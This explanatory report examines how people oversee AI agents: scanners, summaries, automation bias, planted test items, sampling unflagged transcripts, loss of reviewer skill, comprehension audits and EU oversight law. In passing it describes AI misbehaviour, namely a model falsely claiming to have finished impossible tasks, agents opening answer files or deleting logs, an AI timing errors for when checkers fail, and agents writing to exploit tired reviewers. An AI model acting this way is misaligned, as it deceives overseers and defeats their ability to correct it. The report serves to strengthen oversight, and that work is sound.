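The errors may also be correlated, because copies of a model share the same parameters and training data. Suppose ten AI-written studies all conclude a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a real problem. If they miss it independently, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. But if half of each study's risk comes from one mistaken assumption they all share, all ten will miss it in about 10% of cases. Someone who treated the studies as independent would be far too confident, even if she had read each one carefully.

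One response is to have an agent select the few most important studies for people to read. Bowkis and colleagues object that people must then trust the agent's judgement about which studies matter. Using an AI to choose which transcripts people read has the same weakness.

The argument is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues did not measure how often human reviewers miss these errors or how strongly the errors are correlated. They accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, citing as an example OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. People share biases too, as Liu and colleagues found when trained people made the same labelling mistakes. The scanners Mohl and colleagues tested often disagreed about broken tools, which suggests that models from different companies do not always share errors. However, most of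 the models in Shin's experiment omitted the same dangerous findings when their instructions were narrow, even though the models came from several companies. Using a second company's model may therefore help little if it receives the same rubric.

If Bowkis and colleagues are right, returning to the raw record would help overseers notice details that a summary dropped, such as a deleted log file, but it would not help much with errors that people overlook even when they have the full record.

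### Reviewers with and without scanner output

No known study has randomly assigned safety reviewers to read either raw or AI-compiled transcripts. Dubois and colleagues say that much of what researchers know about analysing transcripts comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest future studies of how people and agents should divide research and review.

In the closest comparison, from the study by Mohl and colleagues, graders couldn't see the scanners' output on the transcripts used to develop the scanners, but could see it on those used to test them. Averaged across the four flaws and two models, agreement between graders and scanners on severity was 0.31 without the output and 0.51 with it, and it was higher with the output in seven of the eight combinations of flaw and model. Scanners usually do better on the material used to develop them, so the higher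 agreement on the test transcripts could mean that graders moved towards the scanners' grades, as the policy experts did with GPT-4's labels.

But the average F1 score, which depends only on whether a transcript counted as flawed, hardly changed (0.41 without the output and 0.42 with it). Graders may have adopted the scanners' finer distinctions of severity without changing their minds about which transcripts were flawed. The two sets of transcripts also came from partly different tests, and graders chose the transcripts for each set differently. Either difference could have raised or lowered the scores. Mohl and colleagues created some transcripts with deliberate flaws to help develop the scanners but left them out of these scores, so the comparison does not show whether graders noticed more or fewer known flaws when they could see the scanners' output.

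## Review procedures that make people examine the evidence

If graders drift towards a scanner's grades when they can see them, an obvious remedy is to have them grade before they see the scanner's. An organisation can also mix test items in with the items people review, or change which raw records reviewers read and when. Experiments support some of these procedures, although hardly any of the participants were reviewing AI agents.

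### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The reviewer opens a raw record with the AI's label hidden and writes down her own verdict. She then sees the label and can respond to it, but her first verdict stays on file. This procedure addresses deference, where the anomaly is on her screen but she accepts the AI's labeling of the record as normal.

Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts a decision to make people think it through. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on 199 online workers. For each picture of a meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with reasons, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

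Some people saw the AI's advice immediately, with or without a note on its confidence. Others worked under one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. In another condition, people worked without AI.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
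| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, perhaps because people rejected some good advice or never asked for it. A reviewer might accept that trade-off if a missed anomaly does much more harm than a false alarm. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

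People found the forcing designs more complex. When the advice was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that lets reviewers choose the procedure they like most may therefore end up with a less effective one.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Their evidence is mixed. For meals the AI got wrong, fully correct answers, including the replacement, rose from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait and from 3% to 6% among people low in it. But the two groups had similar gains in picking the right ingredient (21 and 17 points).

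Later tests have been less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had 150 people read testimony about three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's answer gave the verdict the testimony supported, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the answer first.

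However, the people who judged first then saw the wrong answer too, and had to confirm or change their own verdict. At that point only 43.2% gave the right verdict, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, and this difference could be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases also found no lasting advantage to judging first.

In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's mistake outright, while 67 settled on "medium". A reviewer might similarly downgrade "serious" to "possibly worth a look" after seeing a reassuring label. Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that a person should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and someone else should settle disagreements.

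This adds work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which replacing one of two independent radiologists with an AI system increased the number of cases needing arbitration by 38%. The same paper found that a wrong first opinion can mislead a second reader more when it comes from a colleague than when it comes from an AI. The second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high when the wrong opinion came from the AI. Hiding only the AI's labels would therefore not stop reviewers from being misled by each other's mistakes.

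Forcing may also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

One reason could be that people complete the extra step without examining anything. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, some people only clicked "Proceed". Others had to identify an assumption behind at least one step, say what would happen if the most critical step changed, or both.

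People asked to look for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and people asked the what-if question accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". In an analysis that allowed for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group even gave less accurate feedback than the "Proceed" group, so we can't safely conclude that the assumptions prompt helped. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful. The prompts had no wrong answers, and people could satisfy the assumptions prompt by choosing one option for one step, whether or not they had looked for a flaw.

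To judge first, the reviewer also needs the raw record. If she has fifty AI-written summaries, she has to open the transcripts, and reading them at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours, instead of 50 minutes for the summaries. She could judge first on five transcripts chosen at random, but she still wouldn't see anything that triage had left out.

### Planting test items among rare anomalies

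Hiding the AI's labels may not help a reviewer who has read 150 uneventful transcripts in a row and stopped expecting to find anything. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with the baggage-screening task in which misses rose four-fold. Caruso and colleagues report that across many tasks, rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. Real targets are often even rarer than the ones in these tasks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

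Most of the effect seems to come from a stricter criterion for reporting anomalies. Suppose half the records are anomalous, and a reviewer catches 90% of the anomalies and wrongly reports 10% of the normal records. Her sensitivity (d′) is about 2.6 and her criterion (c) is 0. If anomalies become rare and her miss rate rises from 10% to 35% with no change in d′, her false alarm rate falls to about 1.5% and c rises to about 0.9.

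She may have good reason to become stricter. In signal detection theory, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes is

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where p is the share of records that are anomalous. At 1%, this gives her a c of about 1.8, and she would miss about 70% of the anomalies. That is the best policy only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, ln(20) has to come off the top of the fraction, c falls to about 0.6, and she should miss only about a quarter. An organisation that wants few misses therefore needs to tell reviewers how many false alarms it will tolerate.

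*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so they never look at some targets.

The effect might be weaker for people who review transcripts, because they rarely find out whether they were right to pass one. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they learned after each answer whether they were right. Being told repeatedly that there was no target apparently taught them to expect none.

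According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to stop people from missing rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who report it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite research that found better threat detection at airports with the system than at those without it. But those airports may have differed in other ways, and the system's performance data are secret.

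Becker and colleagues ran four experiments on planted items. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary displays. Scattering displays with a T through the session worked about as well as grouping test displays in the middle, and false alarms did not rise.

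The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to a different target. Students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted item contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other.

An eye-tracking experiment suggests why. Overall detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% with planted items, but students didn't inspect more shapes before deciding that a display was empty. They looked first at shapes resembling the letter most common in the planted items. Similarly, if a company planted examples of agents opening the answer file, its reviewers might watch file access more closely but still overlook deleted logs.

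Planted items therefore seem to train people mainly to notice anomalies that someone has already thought of. The benefit may extend to similar anomalies, because Wolfe's group used different guns and knives in the bursts than in the rest of the search. Becker and colleagues think a varied set of planted weapons might improve detection of weapons in general, but they have not tested this. If someone outside the review team devised the items, the items could at least include anomalies the reviewers had not anticipated.

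Planting anomalies would add a moderate amount of work. A random sample of 200 transcripts would contain an average of 0.4 real anomalies in total, so raising the rate to 10% would require 22 planted ones. Reading them would add less than four hours to a job of about 33 hours, but someone would also have to write realistic transcripts and keep them out of the results. The time might be better used another way, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

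Planted items also measure performance. Items added to the flagged pile test only the reviewer, while items added to the ten thousand transcripts before triage test the scanner, the summary and the reviewer together, so a miss could come from any of them. A small number of planted items gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her true catch rate for such items could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

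### Reading raw records first

A reviewer can also miss an anomaly because she doesn't know what an ordinary run looks like, or has only the AI's categories in mind. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), which advises people who build products with language models, recommends reading raw transcripts before using a model to sort them. The reviewer reads 30 to 50 transcripts and notes in her own words what went wrong in each, which researchers call open coding. A model can then propose groups for her notes, but she corrects the groups before the model applies them to other transcripts. She also checks by hand every label she will use to test an AI judge.

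The advice gives examples of mistakes this could prevent. If users keep complaining about "lag", a model may file the complaints under "performance issues", and nobody will notice that slow responses are a recurring problem. It may also group "app crashes after login" with "login takes too long", although they need different fixes.

This recommendation rests on experience, and hamel.dev cites no trials to support it. No known trial has randomly assigned people to read raw transcripts first or to start with an AI's categories, then counted the anomalies each group found. The indirect evidence is reasonably favourable. The policy experts who worked without GPT-4's list ended up with more topics, and people who graded answers for Shankar and colleagues discovered new criteria while grading (criteria drift). The seven-step procedure from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners also includes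 early reading, which is how the researchers found the refusals. But people who list more categories may not detect more anomalies.

Reviewing 50 transcripts at ten minutes each takes a little over eight hours. That is manageable once, but the team would have to repeat the review whenever the agent or its tasks changed substantially. The review is also impractical for runs as long as the one Pilditch and colleagues analysed, and a sample of 50 will often miss rare problems.

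### Sampling what the AI did not flag

Lawyers face a similar problem when software sorts documents for a court case. To find out what the software wrongly discarded, they can use an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. A team that reviews AI agents could do the same with the transcripts its scanner did not flag. This can reveal anomalies that triage missed, and nobody has to specify them in advance.

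The necessary sample size follows from the chance of finding nothing. If a share p of the unflagged records contain an anomaly, a randomly chosen record lacks one with probability 1 − p, and n records all lack one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one anomaly, this must equal 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If an anomaly appears in 1% of records, n is 299, rounded up. If it appears in 0.1%, n is 2,995. These figures assume that the reader notices every anomaly she sees. If she notices only 60% of them, 0.6p replaces p in the formula, and the sample needed for an anomaly in 1% of records grows to 498.

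| Share of unflagged records with the anomaly | Records needed to include one | Records needed to notice one, at a 60% rate | Time to read the larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 | 8 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 83 hours |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,495 | 416 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 832 hours |

The top row matches the advice to read 30 to 50 transcripts, which is about right for problems that affect one run in ten. The reviewer would need more than ten working weeks for the anomalies in the running example, which affect one transcript in 500. (The formula assumes a very large pile, so with 9,950 unflagged transcripts the bigger samples could be somewhat smaller.) She could spread the work out. Reading 50 unflagged transcripts a month for ten months would give her a 95% chance of noticing an anomaly that affects 1% of transcripts, provided it kept occurring at the same rate.

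A sample with no anomalies is easy to overinterpret. Suppose a reviewer reads 299 of 9,950 unflagged transcripts and finds no anomalies. Even if she never misses one, the 9,950 could contain up to about 100 anomalous transcripts at the 95% confidence level. If she notices only 60% of anomalies, they could contain up to about 165.

Her noticing rate may also be lower than usual in this sample, because triage has made anomalies rarer by removing many of them. At a 40% rate, she would need 748 records instead of 498 to notice an anomaly found in 1% of them. One solution is to mix flagged and unflagged transcripts, much as Mohl and colleagues sampled from both, without showing her which ones the AI flagged. This makes anomalies more common in her pile. Adding planted anomalies would also provide an estimate of her noticing rate, though only for anomalies like the planted ones.

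### The evidence for a wider set of supports

Mitchell and colleagues list 23 ways to support people who oversee AI agents, in six groups. Some are features that developers would build, and others are rules for the organisations that use agents. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Group | Examples | Tests on related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Judging first, choosing when to see the AI's output, answering questions about one's reasoning, verifying before a consequential action | Mixed results for the first three, no known trial of the last with reviewers |
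| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do without approval, reviewing related actions together, automated checks, interfaces that direct attention | Programmers often accepted faulty code that had passed automated checks, little evidence on the rest |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and disagreements, planting errors, auditing past decisions | Planted targets helped people find similar targets, and review time was a rough guide to success among programmers |
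| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI, training in judging AI output, training in recognising one's own lapses | Training did not prevent automation bias in older research |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts | No known trial with reviewers of AI agents |
| Role design | Choosing experts, separating reviewers from people who benefit from approval, rewarding careful review | Experienced programmers fixed more hidden defects, and rewards helped in a laboratory search |

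The laboratory search in the last row comes from *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, which found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, although rarity affected performance more than reward did. A small accuracy bonus had no noticeable effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, so how a reward is designed probably matters.

Two of the monitoring ideas are new proposals by Mitchell and colleagues. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire, which could mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight.

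Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to improve it. If a company requires reviewers to open every flagged transcript, its log will soon show that they open them all, whether or not they read any. Companies could also use the data for workplace surveillance, which might make reviewers even more concerned with looking thorough.

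People can click on evidence, wait before moving on, or even look at it without examining it. Becker and colleagues describe attempts to use an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. This neither made searches more thorough nor reduced the prevalence effect. In their own eye-tracking experiment, planted items improved detection even though people inspected no more shapes. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the number of sources students clicked on did little to predict their scores.

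Requiring reviewers to give an answer found only in the raw record might be more useful. For instance, before accepting the label "tool failure", a reviewer could have to copy the command that failed and say what the agent did next. This resembles the specific tests that helped programmers find silent defects, although no known experiment has tested it with transcripts. The check would also have to be quick. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Linking to the exact passage instead of the top of a long transcript could make checking easy enough.

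No procedure helps if reviewers lack the time or authority to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A reviewer who must approve fifty summaries in an hour is in roughly that position, no matter how many questions the procedure requires her to answer.

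Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several supports. They point out that breaks, audits and planted errors can work even when a reviewer doesn't realise her judgement has slipped, and suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss would be a poor trigger, because a reviewer who normally notices 60% of anomalies will miss 40% of them on an ordinary day. She would miss three in a row only about 6% of the time.

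## Keeping and testing reviewers' skill across an organisation

Any review procedure relies on people who can still recognise an anomaly, and an organisation could try to preserve that ability by requiring practice. US regulators already require practice in two safety-critical jobs. As Gan and Gan summarise the rules, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter to keep active status. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. All operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have taken off and landed the same type of aircraft at least three times in the past 90 days.

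In seven 8-hour shifts a quarter, a reviewer could read about 336 raw transcripts at ten minutes each. If she notices 60% of the anomalies in them, she would have a 33% chance each quarter of noticing a kind of anomaly that occurs in one transcript in 500, and an 80% chance over a year. Practice on randomly chosen transcripts could therefore also catch anomalies that triage missed.

A quota works only if it counts the right thing, and the number of landings is a poor measure of how much a pilot flies by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to build manual flying into normal operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at manual flying, and that it would have difficulty finding out how often they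 flew manually. A company that encourages its reviewers to read raw transcripts but never checks how many they read would have the same problem.

The skills that fade fastest seem to be the ones reviewers need most. Gan and Gan cite a review that found that, without practice, people lose cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones. They also cite simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation kept their control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flying requires. Long experience may offer little protection. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual precision approach better than total flying experience did. That study was observational, so pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways.

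### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

Pilots and reactor operators practise because regulators require it. In a paper published in September 2026, Gan and Gan modelled how much skill an organisation would keep if it could decide for itself. Suppose a software company's staff review code changes with help from an automated checker, and catch some errors that the checker misses. If the checker improves, it leaves fewer errors for them to catch, so training them prevents less harm while the checker works. A company that weighs the cost of training against the harm from missed errors will therefore train less. In the model, it does this even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm.

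The model adds up evidence from different sources in units of d′², the square of the sensitivity measure introduced earlier. With false alarms fixed at 5%,

d′² = 0.25 + human skill + checker

share of errors detected = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Here 0.25 is what people without special training contribute, Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion, and 1.645 is the threshold that produces 5% false alarms. By this formula, adding 5.12 units of skill raises detection from 13% to 75% when there is no checker, from 47% to 87% with a weak checker worth 2.25 units, and from 99.1% to 99.9% with a strong checker worth 16 units.

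Gan and Gan calculated how much skill an organisation would keep with each of three checkers, and what would happen when the checker failed after working for a long time:

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human skill kept | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
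| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods into the failure | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker still misses fewer errors in the long run (8.8%) than the one with the weak checker (15.0%), even though the checker is down a fifth of the time. During failures, however, it misses more (41.3% compared with 23.0%), and someone who looked only at the overall figure would not see this.

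The organisation with the best checker could keep enough skill to detect at least half of errors during any failure by adding about 15% to its costs, which would still be lower than those of either organisation with a worse checker. It does not do so voluntarily because failures are too rare to justify the expense. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has even less reason to pay. With the medium checker, one that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. This is an argument for having regulators set a minimum skill level, as they do for reactor operators.

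### Lasting until new training helps

A company might plan to retrain its reviewers once the checker fails, but training takes time. In Gan and Gan's example, the company needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure begins. If it starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before help arrives. To have 1 left after three rounds of losses, it must start with

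1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

It therefore needs a reserve of about 37%. In the table's units, a team needs a skill level of 2.46 to detect half of errors without a checker. A team that starts at exactly that level and loses 10% each period would detect only 41% by the fourth period. To still detect 50% then, it would have to start at about 3.37. The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already due to qualify, or if checking by hand during the failure restores some of the lost skill.

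Accepting more false alarms can also make up for missing skill, because reviewers then report errors on weaker evidence. As mentioned earlier, accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% when the strong checker first fails. If ten of 1,000 changes contain an error, the organisation would catch about three more errors but also get about 150 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile for a few weeks, as long as someone has time to investigate every alarm.

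### What the model assumes

Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the argument. Nobody has measured how fast reviewers of AI systems lose skill or how long they take to regain it. The closest evidence comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, where unaided detection fell, but the fall had several possible causes besides lost skill.

The central result also depends on the checker replacing human skill. If interpreting a checker's output takes expertise, a better checker could make skill more valuable. When an organisation's limit on the false-alarm rate is below about 2.3%, the result is guaranteed only if untrained people using the checker would catch at least half of the errors.

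Several other assumptions fit AI-compiled evidence poorly. In the model, everyone knows when the checker has failed, whereas an omission from a summary can go unnoticed. The model covers only errors of a specified kind, not unanticipated anomalies. It also assumes that errors are no more likely when the checker is down, but an AI system trying to avoid detection might wait for that moment. Gan and Gan point out that a minimum level of detection still helps in that case, because it applies to every failure, however rare. But the system could choose errors outside the specified kind or make many attempts.

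Volume may be an even bigger problem. If the scanner that sorts the ten thousand monthly transcripts breaks down, the reviewer can read only 200 at random, and these will contain 0.4 anomalies on average. She would find an average of 0.30 at the 75.0% detection rate in the table and 0.09 at the 21.5% rate, both far fewer than the six she would find with triage in the earlier example. Skill cannot replace a scanner that mainly provides coverage. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need to delay decisions, suspend the service or keep a second checker instead. For a company with this many transcripts, pausing the agents may be the only adequate response.

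### Testing people without the AI

Gan and Gan propose routine unaided tests to find out how much skill reviewers have kept. The tests would use new cases for which independent experts have established the right answer, and testers can plant errors if real ones are too rare. Reviewers would work through some cases with the checker and some without, and testers would count both false alarms and misses.

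The same cases can also show whether reviewers use the checker properly. If people and the checker supply independent evidence, and people use all of it, their separate d′² scores should add up to their joint score. Suppose that reviewers score 2.71 alone, which means detecting 50% of errors, and that the checker scores 6.25. Together they should score 8.96 and detect 91%. If they detect only 83%, their joint score is about 6.8, and roughly a third of the checker's contribution is lost. Perhaps the reviewers defer to the checker instead of combining its evidence with their own, or perhaps both rely on the same evidence. A checker that only passes or fails each case would also cause some of the shortfall, because a pass or fail carries less information than a graded score. Testing the checker alone on recent work can show whether it has deteriorated unnoticed.

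Slow decay is much harder to measure. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 clean cases measures d′² with a standard error of about 0.8, while a one-period loss in their example is only 0.37. An organisation would need to test roughly 75 reviewers twice each to have an 80% chance of detecting such a loss. At ten minutes per transcript, each test would take a reviewer 33 hours. A loss as large as the difference between 5.12 and 0.48 would probably show up in one team's results, so small organisations could detect serious losses but not early ones.

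Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, work under supervision if they fell below it, and take regular unaided tests. The amount of practice they needed would depend on the required detection rate rather than a fixed number of hours. To find out whether AI causes a decline, Gan and Gan propose giving an AI checker to teams in random order and testing everyone without it before and after. Comparing teams that already have the checker with teams still waiting for it would help separate its effects from other changes over time, which the Polish study could not do.

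Counting staff cannot replace such tests. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large AI research conference, rose by 60%. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 32%. Similarly, a company could hire many people to read flagged transcripts and still lack people who can settle the difficult cases.

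### Asking researchers to explain their work

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for leading AI companies, where agents now do much of the research. The audits test understanding instead of detection. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, would choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They would then call in the people who directed the work and accepted its results, even if AI agents did most of the work. The meeting would last about 90 minutes and take place at short notice, so that nobody had time to cram.

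The contributors could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. How much they would have to know depends on the subject:

| Subject | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, and reasons for the main decisions | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| Why the trained model behaves as it does | No more than the field in general understands |

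Someone in the room would have to answer each important question, but no one person would need to answer them all. If the team failed, the company would have to halt every release that depended on the work, including internal use, until the team showed that it understood the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal, and individuals would face no disciplinary action. An overdue meeting would have the same consequences as a failure until it took place.

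Bodkin and colleagues think this is necessary partly because the rate of review comments more than halved in the 2,135 open-source AI repositories they studied. Review seems to have fallen most for "fleet" accounts, which merged at least 300 code changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. However, the June rate was 44% in repositories that were active throughout, so much of the decline comes from changes in which repositories were counted.

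Comments are also an uncertain sign of understanding, because a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to say. Even outside the fleet accounts, only 20% to 26% of merged changes received any comment on a specific line. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such figures cannot prove whether reviewers understood the code, and would use them mainly to choose what to audit.

### Explaining is different from noticing

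Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the audits with two fictional cases, which they edited from an AI model's drafts. In one, a team has built software that tests versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. The team leader explains the design well but wrongly says that the software excludes any run that stops early. It actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a version with an unfinished run could be promoted. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

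This audit exposes a serious fault that the team had not noticed, but only because the auditor asks a follow-up question about unfinished runs. An audit of this kind tests whether people can answer someone else's questions, but not whether they can decide for themselves what to question, as a reviewer must.

In the other case, an engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points, reruns the test and gets a normal result. She cannot explain the swing or justify excluding the first run, and she forgot to log the anomaly in the bug tracker. Her team still passes because she noticed the anomaly, knew its plausible causes and understood the weakness in her analysis when the auditors questioned her. Bodkin and colleagues separate poor judgement from a lack of understanding, partly so that people have less reason to hide mistakes. But this means a team could pass its audits while regularly dismissing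 anomalies that matter.

Understanding probably helps people notice problems, since the more experienced programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more hidden defects. But it isn't enough, because even expert radiologists overlooked the gorilla. An auditor could test both understanding and noticing by planting an error in a copy of the team's work and asking the team to review it before the questions begin. This would test noticing only for errors the auditor had thought of.

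The audits examine researchers on work they directed, so they would also need adapting for people who review transcripts. An auditor could ask a reviewer to explain, without AI, why she judged a run normal. This would show whether she had understood the run or only accepted its label, but it would not cover runs that were filtered out in triage before she saw them.

The time audits take limits how many a company can carry out. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and company staff about 150, not counting the auditors' initial training or giving them access. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, enough to read about 270 transcripts at ten minutes each. If 10% of the company's work would fail an audit, 22 randomly chosen audits would have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company would need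 45 audits for the same chance, or about 2,000 auditor hours.

No company has tried the audits yet, and the proposed trial would not show whether they work, because if few teams failed, either the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. The threat of an audit might help by itself. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

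### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not require unaided tests or comprehension audits. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits and monitor it, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies". They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. For systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

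The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company's coding agent will often fall outside the high-risk categories, and Articles 14 and 26 then don't require anyone to read its transcripts.

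The two articles require competence but do not say how to maintain or measure it. They set no minimum amount of practice, require no test without AI, and do not say whether an overseer must see raw records or may rely on an AI system's summaries. The competence overseers need depends on what the oversight is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the two together outperform either alone. A company that expects its staff to take over needs to know what they can do unaided. One that aims only for good joint performance could argue that unaided skill is unnecessary, and the Act does not clearly rule out that argument.

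The provision on automation bias is also weak, because it only requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias. Earlier research found that training and instructions do not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address system design and working conditions as causes of the bias. It also argues that a duty about awareness is difficult to enforce. Some companies may be treating the competence requirement as a formality. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

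More detailed rules could still fill these gaps. The Digital Omnibus calls for Commission guidelines on both articles, and companies that follow official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management has appeared so far, and the rest are still in development. The Omnibus has also relaxed a broader duty on staff knowledge. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now only have to take measures to help staff develop it.
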